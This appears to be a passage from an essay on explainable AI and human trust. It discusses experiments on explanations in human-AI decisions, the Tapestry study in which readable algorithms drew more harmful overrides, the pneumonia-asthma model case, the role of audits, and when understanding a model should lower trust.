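*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to avoid the problem in the worked example, where a better model makes any increase in acceptance look helpful. The study recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

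Participants had a small financial incentive to answer correctly. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus of at least 50 cents if they got more than 90 per cent right. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, so nobody could earn the bonus just by copying its answers.

Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME in some versions and by one of the researchers in others. Some versions highlighted evidence only for the AI's answer, and others also highlighted evidence for the alternative.

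On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted evidence for the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved accuracy, and explanations added no significant further gain.

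On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the advice more convincing whether it was right or wrong, as in the second row of the table in the worked example. This time the two effects left no overall benefit, because the AI was not much more accurate than the people.

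Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of its mistakes on these reviews were in cases that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. They could do so because the website told them after every case whether they had been right. This feedback may also help explain why people and AI together did well in all three tasks, as Berger and colleagues would predict. Even with the feedback, explanations were no more useful overall than a simple confidence score.

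The researchers also tried explaining both sides only when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, which is desirable, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to a logic question still has to work out the right one.

Participants liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw adaptive explanations with phrases picked by a researcher said the AI's help was useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that judged its explanations by such a survey would conclude that they worked.

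These were explanations of opaque models, so the results apply only indirectly to transparent ones. The logic questions are an extreme case. No software could produce sensible explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, using an exam guide for the correct ones. People who found these arguments persuasive learned nothing about how the AI had reached its answer. People can see how a transparent model actually reached its answer, but this can also persuade them of a wrong one. For example, a rule that predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior offences sounds reasonable in every case it covers, even when the person is never arrested again.

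### A readable algorithm at a fashion company

A field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, compared a readable algorithm with an opaque one. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. They received the readable algorithm's recommendations for half of their decisions and the opaque one's for the other half.

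Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a readable algorithm and an opaque one. The readable algorithm was a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks. If a store sold 10, 20 and then 30 handbags, and the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the recommendation would be 2 + 6 + 15, or 23 handbags. The opaque algorithm was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

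The allocators overrode the readable algorithm more often than the opaque one, at least when they felt very uncertain about demand. Their decisions with it also led stores to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and earn less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing at a similar level, so these results were not due to the readable one giving much worse advice.

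To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision makers. When the readable algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators looked for the reason and made up a story to explain it. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that last week's 30 sales were a fluke and send 15. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators believed they understood the process better than they did. They could not examine how the opaque model reached its recommendations, so they tended to accept them.

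The allocators understood the readable algorithm better, at least in that they could follow its arithmetic, but they relied on it less. Given what happened to sales, their lower reliance was not justified. This result goes against the simple view that understanding a model increases trust in it.

The experiment doesn't show that readability alone was responsible. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. The researchers think this reassured them, and attribute the result to the combination of this reassurance and the difference in readability. The algorithms also used different information. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to doubt an average of the last three weeks, even if acting on such doubts did more harm than good overall. A cleaner experiment would give all the allocators the same recommendations from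 the same algorithm, with the same endorsement, and show the formula to only half of them.

Another retailer, Zara, had more success by giving managers clearer feedback on their own decisions. Its managers often overrode a tool that recommended prices, especially when they had too many recommendations to check. According to IESE Business School, Zara then changed its dashboards to show managers more clearly how much revenue their decisions brought in. The managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more, although they had learned more about the results of their choices, not about how the tool worked. This fits Berger and colleagues' emphasis on feedback.

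### The asthma rule

The best case for the chain comes from medicine, where experts found a dangerous error because they could read the model. Lipton's example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk is based on a real dataset. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), is the best-known account of the example.

In an earlier project with this data, a neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the simpler models. But a rule-based model trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the network had probably learned the same thing. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. They could have tried to correct it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other patterns like this it had learned.

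Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM, in which anyone could look up the term for asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could attribute the lower death rate among patients with asthma to the intensive care they received. Doctors could also delete the term without changing the predictions for patients who didn't have asthma.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error. Other past patients with asthma would have received the same intensive care, so the model would have scored better on their records by rating them as low-risk. Reading the model made it possible to find the mistake before it affected anyone's treatment.

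Deleting the asthma term doesn't fully solve the problem. The model then treats asthma as having no effect, though doctors believe it is harmful, and the data can't show how harmful it would be without the extra care. If the analysts retrained the model without asthma as a feature, features correlated with asthma might take over its role. The doctors had the advantage of knowing enough to notice the problem and look for related ones.

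Jacovi and colleagues help explain why this worked. They say that a person gains trust from a model's reasoning only if she understands the reasoning and it matches what she already has reason to expect. A patient with no medical training could read the asthma term as easily as a doctor but would have no reason to object to it, so the readable model would be no more trustworthy to him than an opaque one.

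The doctors and the allocators at Tapestry both saw a surprising result, thought of a reason for it and overruled the model. But the doctors had independent medical evidence that asthma is dangerous, while the allocators often had only a plausible story. The doctors and researchers also made one change before anyone used the model, and had time to consider and test it. The allocators made many separate decisions, each with little chance to check their reasoning. The apartment experiments fit this pattern, since the formula helped the researchers find the model's errors but did not help the participants.

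Transparency therefore seems most useful when a few knowledgeable people examine a model before others use it. But the asthma case is only one example, and it became famous because experts found the problem. It doesn't show how often experts who inspect a readable model miss a serious error or "correct" a surprising but true pattern.

### Trusting someone else's inspection

Most people who depend on a model will never read it. A patient can still have good reason to trust a model if she has good reason to trust a competent person who has examined it. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust by proxy. They write that extrinsic trust can also come from the model's record in use or its results on test cases.

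An outside auditor makes the chain from understanding to trust longer but more plausible. The auditor understands the model, the developer fixes the problems the auditor finds, and other people rely on the result. Only the auditor needs the time and knowledge to understand the model. Auditing a transparent model directly also avoids some difficulties of auditing an opaque one through a surrogate, such as missing inputs or a surrogate that uses the wrong feature.

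The value of an auditor's approval depends on how often she would have withheld it. Suppose 20 of every 100 medical models have a serious flaw. An auditor rejects 15 of these and also wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones. She approves 77 models, of which 5 are flawed, so a hospital that picks an approved model faces a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 20. If she approved every model, for example because the developers paid her and she feared losing their business, the risk would still be 20 per cent. Hospital staff might trust the approved models just as much in both cases, but their trust would be warranted only in the first.

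The audit also has to cover the contract that matters to the person relying on it. A defendant who worries about racial bias learns nothing about it from an audit of overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues add that an evaluation is trustworthy only if its cases resemble those the model will be used on later. An audit of a pneumonia model may not hold for a hospital that treats asthma differently, or for the same hospital after the developer updates the model.

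People already trust models because of who made or tested them, sometimes with little understanding of how they work. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but these did little to change how they saw or used the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit. The allocators at Tapestry likewise accepted a model their colleagues had helped test.

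This kind of trust can be warranted. If the colleagues at Tapestry tested the model properly and would have spoken up about poor results, their involvement was good evidence of its quality. If they had only attended a few meetings, the allocators would have been reassured for no good reason. These cases show that people respond to endorsements, but not that they can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. The argument for audits depends partly on that ability.

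### When understanding should lower trust

Someone who understands a bad model should trust it less. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count both warranted trust and warranted distrust as goals of explanation. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from a 2022 paper by Rudin and colleagues, who advocate transparent models but say that these do not necessarily create trust and instead let people decide whether to trust them.

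Understanding a model can improve people's decisions even if they follow its advice less often. Suppose again, as in the earlier example, that 80 of 100 recommendations are right and that people at first accept 80 per cent of all advice. After learning how the model works and where it tends to fail, they accept 75 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong. They now follow the model 68 times instead of 80, so trust has fallen if it is measured by how often they accept advice. But they make 72 right decisions instead of 68, because they reject 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 4 and accept only 4 fewer pieces of right advice.

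Understanding a model can also change which cases people trust it with, without changing their average trust. A credit model might be right 90 per cent of the time for applicants with a regular salary and 50 per cent of the time for the self-employed. A loan officer who knows only that it is right about 70 per cent of the time has no basis for treating the two groups differently. Once she knows the pattern, she can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the self-employed, for whom it does no better than chance. If a survey asked her to rate her trust in the model from 1 to 10, she might give the same answer before and after learning this.

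A fall in trust isn't necessarily good. At Tapestry, the allocators' doubts led them to reject good advice too often. To judge whether a fall in trust is warranted, an organisation needs to know how often its staff accept the model's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.

This is harder outside a laboratory. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a hospital that treats a patient intensively can't see what would have happened otherwise. Either could instead give staff past cases with known outcomes, mix in some advice that it knows to be wrong, and compare staff who can see the model's workings with staff who can't. For the pneumonia model, the wrong advice should include rating a patient with asthma as safe to send home.
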